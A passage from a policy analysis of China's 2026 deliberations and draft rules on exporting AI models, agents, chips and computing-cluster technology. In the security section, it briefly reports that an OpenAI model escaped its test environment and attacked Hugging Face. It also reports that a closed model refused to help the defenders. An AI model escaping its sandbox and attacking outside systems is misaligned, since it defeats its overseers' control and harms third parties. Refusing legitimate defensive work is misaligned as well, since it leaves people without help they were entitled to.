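| Models | Limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open | Limits on foreigners downloading weights |
| Training data | Not mentioned | Limits on sending key data overseas |
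| Chips | Not mentioned | Limits on foreign companies making advanced chips from Chinese designs |
| Start-ups | Who may fund them | Who may buy them |

The Financial Times confirmed that the ministry was consulting the three AI companies about limiting foreign access, and specified that the discussions concerned downloads of model weights. A limit on downloads would still let foreign customers use apps and APIs, as would the October draft, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Financial Times report was also broader than the earlier Reuters report, whose sources had talked about only the most advanced models. Reuters' summary of the Financial Times story mentions no such restriction.

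The two reports may share sources, since the same person could be described as "involved in" the talks and "familiar with" them. But the Financial Times reported new details about data and chips, which suggests that it had at least one source of its own or that its sources had attended different meetings. Reuters also could not immediately verify the story, which would be a little surprising if the same people had spoken to both. The consultations are therefore fairly well supported, but the details about data and chips rest on two unnamed people.

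### Training data, chip designs and takeovers

The limit on training data could affect how Chinese companies build their models. In the Asia Society collection *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin wrote that Chinese companies still trained frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through partners abroad. Such a company has to send its training data to the foreign data centre, and the finished weights are then already outside China. A rule on exporting weights might not cover them, so officials who wanted to control such a model would have a reason to control the data first.

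Such a rule would affect some companies more than others. Paul Triolo, another contributor, wrote that Moonshot AI had allegedly used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, while Z.ai had trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips. Moonshot AI would have to find more computing power in China, where engineers described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones.

The chip proposal concerned designs by companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. A designer without its own factory sends its plans to a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC. If Beijing restricted this, the designer would have to use a Chinese factory or wait for permission. It would be odd for the industry to want this, because Chinese contacts told Graylin that access to TSMC was one of the things they hoped to get from Washington.

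The Financial Times' sources said the limits on takeovers were mainly meant to close the loophole that Beijing blamed for the Manus sale. On 23 July, two days after the report, commerce ministry official Meng Huating said the ministry would speed up its revision of the rules on foreign takeovers of domestic companies, according to Zhitong Finance's *Ministry of Commerce* (2026). But Meng was describing plans to attract foreign capital, so the statement doesn't confirm the report. It is also unclear whether rules on buying domestic companies would cover one that had already moved to Singapore, as Manus had.

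### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

Between the two reports, on 17 July, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", according to the official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026). He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, and said China was ready to be more open.

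Xi aimed the speech partly at Washington. He objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Ng and Chan of the Associated Press took as a criticism of American limits on sharing technology in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026). In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (2026), Zheng of the German broadcaster DW described "open source" and "inclusive AI" as Beijing's argument for its vision of global governance.

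But Xi also wanted AI to be "secure and controllable". He called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems, and for measures to prevent a loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

A speech by China's top leader is stronger evidence of policy than a ministry's consultation, because officials and companies take guidance from it. But Xi's speech was vague on the question the ministry was discussing. He did not mention model weights or promise that companies could publish whatever they built. The commerce ministry evidently didn't think he had ruled out controls, since it proposed them three months later.

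### Could a rule for frontier models fit the speech?

A rule covering only frontier models would fit most of what Xi said. Companies could keep publishing most of their models, and officials could cite his passages on control when they held back a dangerous one. Two analysts expected something like this. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote in the DigiChina forum that Xi was not ready to abandon open source, but she predicted more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and contributed to the collection by Graylin and colleagues, expected Beijing to prohibit clear misuse and "unchecked capabilities" while exploring risk tiers. She saw little incentive for a blanket ban.

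Xi's objection to overstretching national security is harder to reconcile with a Chinese limit on frontier models, which would presumably rest on national security too. Other governments could accuse Beijing of doing what it condemned. Chinese officials could reply that a narrow rule doesn't overstretch the concept, but this would be more convincing for a model that can break into computers than for the longer list in the Financial Times, which also included chip designs and takeovers.

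Restrictions could also hurt China's reputation for openness. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, its new top model, on 16 July, the day before the speech, and the introduction to the DigiChina forum called the timing "seemingly coordinated". If so, Beijing was promoting the kind of model whose release it was considering limiting. China's reputation for openness comes mostly from its best models, so withholding even a few of them could damage it disproportionately.

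Lab leaders at the conference told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their weights. He offered three possible explanations: the labs were not yet involved, officials disagreed with one another, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed models. If the press reports are right, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were already involved, though their research heads may not have attended the meetings. A simpler explanation is that the lab leaders may not have wanted to tell a foreign visitor about confidential talks with a regulator. They may also have been telling the truth, since a ministry can ask for opinions about a future rule without pressing anyone to follow it now.

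The third explanation looks the best because it also fits the Financial Times' account, the later draft and DeepSeek's plans. Graylin reported that DeepSeek was now partly state-owned and still intended to publish its weights.

### Security and control over releases

Trivium China made the most concrete security argument on 8 July, in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). If a Chinese company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, Americans without access to the best American models could use it to attack China. They could also use it to attack other countries, which might blame Beijing for allowing its release.

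The same weights can also help defenders. In July an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked the download site Hugging Face. Loke wrote that defenders used GLM-5.2 after a closed American model refused to help. This is one reason a security team might want a model that no foreign company can switch off or forbid it to use. But GLM-5.2 was less capable than Mythos, so the incident doesn't settle whether publishing a much stronger model would help defenders more than attackers.

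Trivium China also gave a broader explanation for the talks. Washington was working with American companies to decide who could use dangerous models and when, and Beijing wanted "a similar function". Trivium China said Chinese regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or to choose its users. This is compatible with Webster's view that Beijing can stop a release if it wants to, since officials can telephone a company even without a procedure that every developer knows about and has to follow.

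An export rule would serve only part of that function. It could keep weights from leaving China but would not by itself stop a company from offering a dangerous closed model to millions of Chinese users. A regulator would also need someone to test models before release. Triolo considered the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable Chinese institution for this, but found little public evidence that it could legally demand access to other developers' unreleased models. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be testing those of its competitors.

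The American order in June was also a poor model for a standard procedure, since it came by letter and lasted only 18 days. If Beijing wanted to copy anything, it was more likely the power to intervene than the way Washington had used it.

### Fear of danger or fear of leaks?

Analysts disagreed about how much safety had to do with the talks. Arcesati thought it was unclear whether the discussion of export controls came from worry about AI systems getting out of control or from a "growing preoccupation with technology and know-how leakage". Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real change in Beijing's attitude to safety because Chinese models had progressed. In Lu's view, officials could treat the dangers of the most powerful systems as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged.

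Graylin was more sceptical. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information, and he found little attention to catastrophic misuse. Triolo attended the same conference and thought this was beginning to change.

The two motives would lead to different rules. Officials worried about danger would test each model for harmful abilities and hold back any that had them, perhaps even from Chinese users. If they were mainly worried about leaks, they would try to keep valuable technology in China whether or not it was dangerous. The Financial Times' list fits the second motive better, since neither stopping TSMC from making a chip to Huawei's design nor blocking the sale of a start-up makes an AI model safer. The fear of Mythos that Reuters' sources described fits the first motive better, and the ministry may well have had both.

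### Keeping a lead and gaining bargaining power

The case for guarding technology is weaker in AI models, where China was mostly behind, than in fields where it leads. American companies had less to learn from Chinese weights than Chinese companies did from American ones, but they could still learn something, particularly about building good models cheaply. In a statement of 27 July, the commerce ministry said that American companies used Chinese models for distillation, according to MLex's *China warns US against sanctions on Chinese AI companies over model distillation* (2026).

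A limit on downloads would not stop competitors from distilling a model, because they can also do it through an API. Loke doubted that Beijing cared so much about a lead. She argued that by building its strategy around openness, Beijing had implicitly rejected the idea that being a few months ahead at the frontier would be decisive.

Another possible motive was bargaining power with Washington. Fortune (2026) described the talks as the latest in a long series of tit-for-tat trade restrictions between the two countries, and Semafor wrote that both were trying to put a "silicon curtain" around their best technology. China had become more willing to use export controls. On 29 June it added 20 Japanese entities to its control list, the third such round in six months, according to RSIS's *From “Apprentice” to Practitioner* (2026).

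But RSIS attributed the strength of these controls partly to China's dominance of what it restricts, and China doesn't dominate AI models to the same degree. American companies that lost access to the next Chinese model would have other choices. Some people in Washington wanted to restrict Chinese models anyway, and a threat to withhold them would put little pressure on a government that was considering a ban. The threat would matter more to the American start-ups that depend on cheap models, and they might then lobby Washington on China's behalf.

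### Lost revenue and developers

The strongest commercial objection was that Chinese AI companies needed revenue from abroad. Graylin reported that text models and general assistants earned little in China and that an increasing share of the companies' revenue came from other countries. Trivium China warned that cutting off all foreign access to new models could "tank China's global competitiveness".

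This objection is much weaker against a limit on downloads alone, because foreigners who could no longer download the weights might pay for the company's API instead. Schaefer pointed out that companies already had a growing reason to close their best models, because frontier training is expensive and a closed model brings in more revenue. A rule against publishing weights could help a company that wanted to close its models but feared losing developers to a more open competitor, since the competitor would have to close its models too.

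The companies would still lose the free improvements and tools that outside developers often make for open models. They would also lose many American customers, who would refuse to switch to the companies' own servers.

### The appeal to poorer countries

Semafor argued that curbs could undermine Beijing's pitch to lower-income countries that its open models were a cheaper tool for development than America's restrictive ones. The timing was awkward because on 16 July, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. Schaefer described the organization partly as a way of getting poorer countries to adopt Chinese AI.

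A supporter of restriction could reply that a ministry in Laos or a hospital in Pakistan rarely needs the world's best model. Trivium China similarly said that foreign users often choose Chinese models because they are good enough and cheap enough for low-risk work. Those models would remain available under a rule that covered only frontier models, and the training places and cooperation centres that Xi promised don't depend on publishing frontier weights.

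That answers the practical objection better than the political one. A foreign company or state can cut off a government that relies on an API, but not one that has downloaded the model. On 20 August China's foreign ministry urged all parties to respect the "digital sovereignty" of every nation, according to Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026). Open weights serve that aim much better than an API hosted in China, so an exemption for APIs would not fully make up for a limit on downloads.

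### Why build on a model that may be withheld?

A developer choosing a model also thinks about the next version. Much of the work of adapting software to GLM-5.2 will still be useful with its successor, but only if the developer can get it. Even a small chance that Beijing will withhold the successor is a reason to choose another model, or at least to build the software so that switching models is easy.

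Schaefer said the popularity of Chinese open models gave Beijing a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make the world depend on Chinese AI, because the United States offered few cheap, open alternatives. That opportunity might not last, since Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised "aggressive" pricing for the company's first premium AI, according to Semafor.

Visible state control could also put customers off. Graylin found that start-ups planning to expand abroad often resist investment from central and local governments because state ownership can be a liability in foreign markets. A commerce ministry licence for each new model might create similar suspicion, although customers worried about hidden flaws might be reassured by the testing.

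The best reply is that developers have few perfectly reliable suppliers to choose from. American companies can withdraw models too, and in June Washington made one do so. A Chinese rule with a clear threshold might worry developers less than months of anonymous reports about what the rule could be. That gives Beijing a reason to decide quickly and publish its decision, whether or not it restricts access.

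### Official statements and the September summit

The commerce ministry and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the Financial Times report. In a later statement, on 27 July, the ministry rejected American claims that Moonshot AI had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, and said distillation was common in both China and the United States. The statement was the Chinese government's first direct reply to those claims, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary.

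In the same statement, the ministry defended Americans' use of Chinese open models. According to MLex, it cited American businesses that opposed restrictions on those models because losing access could make the businesses less competitive. Less than a week earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the ministry was discussing whether to stop foreigners from downloading such models. The two positions are consistent if Beijing mainly cares about who decides on access, but the ministry would find it awkward to repeat the argument after imposing its own limits.

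In August, Chinese officials were also considering a list of countermeasures against the United States, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit*. Bloomberg's sources said officials questioned why Anthropic had denied China access to Mythos for normal purposes. But China also wanted a fairly friendly atmosphere before Xi's planned US visit on 24 September. That gave Beijing a reason not to announce new controls over the summer, although no source has said it delayed them for this purpose.

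On 9 September, the commerce ministry rejected new American announcements about "industrial-scale" distillation and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Triolo had expected the two governments to discuss rules for frontier models for the first time at their September meeting. After the summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Three weeks later, China's commerce ministry published its draft controls.

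## 16 October 2026: the draft export list for AI technology

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, whose two parts differ in legal force. The first part is a draft, which the public could comment on until 15 November. In it, the ministries propose adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. They would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26.

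The second part took effect the same day. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies, including a listed model, must first register the export with the commerce ministry. They don't need a licence under the draft during that period.

Officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and asked research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies to assess it, according to Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to CCTV. Two lawyers who took part, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei of the Beijing firm Dacheng, said officials had repeatedly adjusted the AI entries since an early version a few months before, to keep up with the industry.

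In questions and answers that CCTV News carried, the commerce ministry's spokesperson also said that officials had listened to the main companies. Neither account names the companies or mentions the meetings that Reuters reported, but the spokesperson's statement is the closest the ministry has come to confirming the talks. The dates suggest that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were commenting on an early version of this list.

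### Models trained on protected data

The ministries would prohibit exports of large models that a company trains on China's "core data" and then puts into service, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Rong (2026) describes both entries in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang.

The two terms come from China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. Important data is one level below, and each government department and region draws up its own list of the data that qualifies.

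Yuyuan Tantian explains that these entries apply to models of any size. If officials classed detailed maps of the electricity grid as core data, a power company could not export even a small model trained on them, while a much more capable chatbot might need only a licence. The ministries presumably worry that the weights could reveal the data, since models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

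### Three tests for the most advanced models

A model trained on ordinary data can also be on the restricted list. The draft covers its weights, its checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), its source code and its training methods. The developer would need a licence to export any of these if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP, meaning that training took at least that many arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).
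- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.
- It has a place in the global top ten, in rankings or in use, at the time of export.

These tests define "most advanced", which was undefined in July. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), AI companies expanding overseas could now face clearer restrictions.

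To get a sense of the first number, suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each manage 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they would need about 290 days to reach 10^26. A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before starting, with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

By this formula, a model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token would reach 10^26 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens. But many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Training a model that has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the limit. The draft would still restrict this model because of its parameter count.

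The compute test can also catch models that the parameter test misses. A model with only 300 billion parameters would exceed the 10^26 threshold if it used all of them while training on 60 trillion tokens. Outsiders can count the parameters in a published file, but they usually have to estimate the compute. Officials would depend on the developer's records, and developers would need to know whether to include later training and abandoned runs. The two Dacheng lawyers said their main concern was now whether clearer operating guidance would follow.

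The top-ten test avoids a weakness of fixed numerical thresholds, which ordinary models eventually exceed. It also defines "most advanced" by comparison with models worldwide, not just those in China, so a Chinese model has to be among the world's top ten but doesn't have to beat the American ones.

This test is the hardest to plan around, however. A model might be eleventh when its developer signs a contract with a foreign customer and ninth when the developer is due to deliver the weights, so the developer would then need a licence. Rankings also differ, and two reports on OpenRouter's most popular models in July gave different top fives. A test based on use could restrict a cheap model that is popular for simple work, even if many less popular models are more capable.

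### The American origin of 10^26

The ministries didn't explain why they chose 10^26, but the US government had used the figure before. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department used the same figure in the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that would have put export controls on the weights of closed models.

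President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework. The spokesperson in Beijing said that China had drawn on common international practice. That is consistent with borrowing the number but doesn't prove it, and officials may simply have wanted a round figure that specialists already recognised.

The American framework left out models with published weights, and the Chinese draft also treats them leniently. The two governments differ more in how they treat the buyer's country. Yuyuan Tantian criticises the American framework for sorting destinations by how sensitive Washington considered them, while the Chinese commerce ministry's spokesperson said China's revision was not aimed at any country.

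But the draft doesn't treat all countries exactly alike. The spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports between members of the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization if they are needed for training programmes, technology sharing or joint rule-making. A licence could be easier to get for a project in a member country than for the same project in Germany, which was not a founding member.

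### Agents that plan, cooperate and use tools

The draft also restricts the technology behind AI agents. According to Rong, an agent technology would need a licence if it reaches any one of these levels:

| Ability | Level at which a licence would be needed |
|---|---|
| Planning | Divides a job into at least 20 linked steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing it and 90% success on the steps |
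| Cooperation | Runs at least 60 agents at once, with at least 85% consistency and in no more than twice the time one agent takes |
| Using tools | Works with at least 200 outside tools, chooses the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |

The planning level is lower than it may appear. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, with independent failures, will complete all 20 steps without an error only about 12% of the time. Results also depend on the tasks, since an agent might pass 95% of the steps in an easy job and 60% in a hard one. Companies and officials would need to agree on a set of tasks before they could apply the numbers consistently.

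Separate conditions cover agents that make quick decisions in changing situations. Such an agent must meet all of them:

- It makes decisions at least 20 steps deep or works as part of a group of at least ten.
- It responds within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units.
- It does better than 90% of humans on standard game tests.

Rong associates these conditions with defence technology, but AI built for strategy video games could meet them too. A company could still sell the game abroad, because the draft covers the technology but not products made with it.

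The ministries would prohibit exports of high-performance agents that mainly serve critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The levels in the restricted entry define "high-performance". A company could therefore apply for a licence to export an agent that plans office work, but not to export the same technology adapted mainly for running a power grid.

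### Tools for attack and defence

Two cybersecurity entries come closest to the fears about Mythos that Reuters' sources described. The ministries would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code or mutating it, which means changing it so that security software no longer recognises it. They would restrict but not prohibit exports of AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders use.

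The spokesperson justified the prohibition on safety grounds, saying such technology could be used against infrastructure, defence or government systems, and could endanger China and the rest of humanity if "non-state actors" or malicious groups obtained it. The ministry wanted to keep AI under human control.

It is much less clear how the two entries would apply to a general model. A strong programming model can find vulnerabilities without being designed to, and the same skills may help it write code that exploits them. Its developer could apply for a licence to export it if officials treated it as a vulnerability-finding tool, but could not export it at all if they treated it as malicious-code technology.

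The answer matters most for a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Trivium China warned in July that foreigners could use such a model's published weights to attack China. But the ministries propose automatic licences for open-source AI releases, so the draft would do little to stop publication unless officials decided that the prohibition covered the model. None of the three tests for large models is based on whether a model is dangerous.

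### Computing clusters and chip designs

A computing cluster is a large group of chips that work together on the same job. The draft restricts several technologies for clusters of at least 10,000 accelerator cards, the circuit boards that carry AI chips. These technologies include fast connections between chips, ways to continue training when some chips fail, and ways to combine different types of chip.

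American export controls gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to work on these problems, because a company with weaker chips needs more of them and may have to mix several kinds. According to Rong, the draft would require a Chinese company to get a licence to export the plan for a complete 10,000-card centre to the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to sell a foreign customer the source code of the software that manages such a centre.

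The chip entries cover designs for AI processors, flash memory and working memory. Their conditions include a manufacturing process of 14 nanometres or less and advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one unit. Rong considers this a fairly low threshold that would stop most leading Chinese designers from freely transferring or selling their designs abroad. They could still export finished chips.

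In July the Financial Times' sources had described possible limits on foreign companies making advanced chips from Chinese designs, but under the draft, sending a design abroad for manufacture qualifies for an automatic licence. Officials seem to have decided that they needed to stop foreigners from acquiring the designs, but that Chinese companies still needed foreign factories.

### What foreigners could still use

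The effect on foreign users would depend mainly on how they get a model. The draft and the spokesperson's answers treat the main cases as follows:

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offering a restricted model through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the model controls |
| Putting a lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the model controls |
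| Sharing technology already public through open-sourcing or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Open-sourcing new AI technology | Automatic licence |
| Putting a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Exporting technology to a computing centre abroad that a Chinese company built and runs | Automatic licence |
| Exporting technology for joint research abroad or for international standards | Automatic licence |
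| Putting a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Exporting a model trained on core data | Prohibited |

This would change little for ordinary foreign customers of a closed model, who could keep using the API. But if a foreign bank wanted a private copy on its own servers, the developer would need to get a licence. The API would not be a substitute if the bank wanted the copy to keep its data away from Chinese companies.

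The exemption for online services may not cover prohibited models. In the answers that CCTV News carried, the spokesperson applied it to "restricted" models and didn't mention prohibited ones. The ministry's main test is whether a company sends the technology abroad, and a company doesn't do that by giving foreigners API access to a model trained on core data. But officials who consider the data too sensitive for any export licence might not accept that argument.

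Future open-weight releases can receive automatic licences, as 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reported, so a company could publish a restricted model for the whole world with little delay. But it would need an ordinary licence to give the same file privately to one foreign customer.

Automatic licences for published models make little sense if officials mainly want to keep powerful weights in China, and more sense if they mainly want to stop a foreign company from buying exclusive technology. Anyone can use a published model, including other Chinese companies, and publishing it helps China's reputation for openness. The spokesperson said the licences were meant to support open-source innovation.

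The rule could also weaken the licence requirement. If the ministry refused a private sale, the developer could publish the model, which would then count as public technology, and charge the foreign customer for helping to install it. Few companies would do this with a valuable closed model, because competitors would get it for free, but a company that already planned to publish its model would lose very little.

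Even an automatic licence would give officials advance notice of a release, because the company would have to apply before it published the weights. The spokesperson said only that companies could "basically" export as soon as they reported. If officials later became worried about a particular release, they could delay the licence or stop issuing such licences automatically. They would then have a standard procedure for intervening, which Trivium China said they lacked in July.

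The draft could also affect Chinese companies that train models abroad. A company that runs its own foreign computing centre can get an automatic licence to send restricted source code there, but one that rents chips in a foreign partner's centre may need an ordinary licence unless the work counts as joint research. Companies that depend on rented Nvidia chips would therefore want officials to define "joint research" broadly.

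### Which deals companies have to register

Interim registration applies even if the ministries later change or abandon the draft entries. In the notice, MOFCOM and the science ministry list these triggers:

1. A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling intellectual property.
2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. A foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China.
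4. The commerce ministry specifically requires registration in another case.

The company has to identify itself and the recipient, describe the technology and its intended use, and give the destination and expected price. It can use a single form if it exports several technologies to the same recipient at once. It also has to register exports that began before 16 October but were not complete by then. For example, a company that signed a licensing contract in August and was due to deliver the weights in December would have to register.

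Companies have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. This is fairly easy for a model with 3 trillion parameters, but much harder for an agent close to the 90% success level. A cautious company will probably register when in doubt, so the ministry will learn more about the industry's foreign deals. The spokesperson said one purpose of registration was to find out how much demand there was for such exports.

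Registration is weaker than licensing. The notice doesn't require the company to wait for approval, and it mentions no penalty for failing to register. The registration requirement covers all 40 technologies, including the 14 that the ministries propose to prohibit. Read literally, the notice would let a company export one of those 14 after registering, as long as no other rule forbade the export. Companies would probably be reluctant to report such a deal to a ministry that plans to ban it.

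Open-source releases aren't named among the triggers, but they seem to fit the second one, because an open licence allows people abroad to use Chinese technology. This reading is supported by a report from Yuyuan Tantian that, by 23 October, two leading companies had completed registration and then open-sourced or licensed their technology overseas.

The change-of-control trigger is the most relevant to cases like Manus. If an American company is buying a Beijing start-up that owns a listed agent technology, the start-up has to register before the sale. This applies even if the files stay on the same computers in Beijing, because a foreign company would control them. If the start-up instead sells the technology to a sister company in Singapore, the first trigger applies.

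The commerce ministry can't block either deal through registration alone. But it would learn about them early, and the NDRC could then review a foreign purchase for its effect on national security. In the Manus case, the ministry announced its assessment only after Meta had announced the deal.

Registration could still miss a more gradual departure, in which founders and engineers move to Singapore and build a new version from memory. They may not transfer or license any technology in a form that the company recognises as an export. The June regulation on outbound investment covers such moves better, and would apply to many more AI companies once the new catalogue was in force.

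### How routine was the revision?

The spokesperson described the revision as routine, with the ministries adding some technologies and removing others. The July 2025 revision followed the same procedure. The ministries added technology for making battery cathodes and removed controls on some architectural technologies, according to CGTN's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

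The contents are much less routine. The July 2025 catalogue had 132 items, so adding 40 would make it about 30% longer if each new technology became a separate item. The number of prohibited items would rise from 23 to 37. The AI entries would also span a whole industry, from chip designs to finished models, most of which the previous catalogue did not cover.

CSET's translators thought the battery additions in 2025 showed China's confidence that it led the world in that technology. China had less reason for such confidence about AI models in October 2026, because American companies were still ahead. The ministries restricting the technology therefore probably cared about more than protecting a lead.

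Chinese commentators also took the announcement seriously. The analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) called such updates routine but necessary for national security and for keeping core technologies from leaving the country. Rong described the draft as the start of a stage in which China put "technological sovereignty" first, and thought the Manus case had done much to bring it about. Officials had reason to use calmer language because they were also trying to reassure foreign customers and had just agreed to a dialogue on AI with Washington.

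### What became of the July ideas

The ministries' draft list includes a narrow form of one of the three ideas that Reuters reported in July, and part of a second. It omits the third.

| Idea in the July report | Closest measure in Announcement No. 48 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Limit foreign access to the most advanced models | Licences for exporting the technology of models that meet any of the three tests | Adopted in the draft, with exemptions for online services and automatic licences for open-source releases |
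| Restrict who may fund AI start-ups | Registration when a foreign party gains ownership or control of listed technology | Partly present, without limits on smaller investors |
| Make leaks or theft of AI technology a national security offence | None | Absent |

The draft is much narrower than the original idea sounded in July, when two of Reuters' sources said officials were discussing both closed models and "more open versions". It covers both, but it doesn't restrict the most common way foreigners use closed models, and it makes open-weight models easy to publish. It would mainly affect private transfers of valuable technology to foreign companies.

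Two sources had also said that the limits might apply only to future models. The draft does not restrict models whose weights are already public. A closed model released before October could still need a licence if its developer sent the weights abroad after the new catalogue took effect, because the controls depend on when the weights are exported, not when the model was released.

The change-of-control trigger affects buyers more than investors. An American fund that takes 8% of a start-up normally becomes neither its owner nor its actual controller, so the start-up wouldn't have to register. A fund that gradually gained control would trigger registration, but the notice doesn't bar it from investing. The trigger is closer to the takeover limits in the Financial Times' July report than to the funding limits described by Reuters' single source.

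The Financial Times' sources had also mentioned limits on sending key training data overseas. The draft list's AI entries apply to models trained on protected data, while China's separate rules on cross-border data cover the data itself.

The leak offence may be missing because the ministries could not have created it in an export catalogue, so its absence doesn't show that officials had dropped the idea. The catalogue could make leaks riskier without a new offence. China's regulations on technology imports and exports already allow people who export prohibited technology, or restricted technology without a licence, to be prosecuted for crimes such as smuggling and illegal business operations. Once the draft took effect, an engineer who secretly carried a restricted model's weights to Singapore could face those charges as well as a trade-secret case.

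## October to December 2026: which models and firms the draft would cover

At least four well-known Chinese models met one of the draft's three tests for large models when the ministries published it on 16 October. The ministries didn't name any models, but Rong applied the tests to several in the Nanfengchuang article five days later. Three of the four already had public weights, which the controls would not cover. The draft would therefore mostly affect closed models and unreleased ones.

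### The three tests applied to Chinese models

| Model and developer | Parameters | Test it meets | Public weights? | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | Parameters | Yes | Published version outside the controls |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion, perhaps 3.5 trillion | Parameters | Yes, for an open version | Open version outside the controls |
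| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Parameters | No | Licence needed to export the weights |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 1.6 trillion | Top ten | Yes | Published version outside the controls |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Unclear | Possibly top ten | Yes | Published version outside the controls |
| Unreleased model (ByteDance) | Perhaps several trillion | Probably parameters | No | Licence probably needed to export the weights |
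| Models registered in October (MiniMax) | Unclear | Unclear | Some, according to MiniMax | Interim registration complete |

钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an August article on a Chinese technology site, gives the exact figure for Kimi K3, the higher one for Qwen and the estimate for ByteDance. It isn't very reliable, since it credits Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI. The ByteDance estimate has no other support, but Rong also puts Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max above 2 trillion parameters, so both would meet the test even if the article's exact figures are wrong.

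GLM-5.3 probably doesn't meet the draft's threshold of 2 trillion parameters. The file for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was 1.51 terabytes, which suggests about 750 billion parameters at two bytes each. GLM-5.3 would have to be more than two and a half times as big to reach the threshold.

ERNIE 5.0 is the clearest example of a model the draft would restrict. Baidu, a search company that Reuters did not name among the firms at the talks, would need a licence to install the model on a foreign customer's servers, but not to sell API access.

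In June, Alibaba was keeping its strongest Qwen models closed, but Rong mentions an open-source version of Qwen3.8-Max, so the company seems to have become more open since then. If the version Alibaba sells through its API differs from the open-source one, perhaps because of extra training, the draft would still cover the API version's unpublished weights.

The exemption for public technology also may not cover everything a company used to build an open model, because the draft lists source code and training methods separately from weights. Moonshot AI can't take back the weights of Kimi K3, but it may have kept much of its training code private and would presumably need a licence to sell that code to a foreign company. Rong describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro as "fully" in the public domain, which is right for its weights but not necessarily for its training methods.

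### Why a very large model can stay under the compute limit

Kimi K3 has 40% more parameters than the draft's limit, but it could still be far below the limit of 10^26 FLOP. The usual estimate of training compute counts only active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

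That is about a quarter of the test's compute threshold. Even if later training doubled the total, it would still be less than half the threshold.

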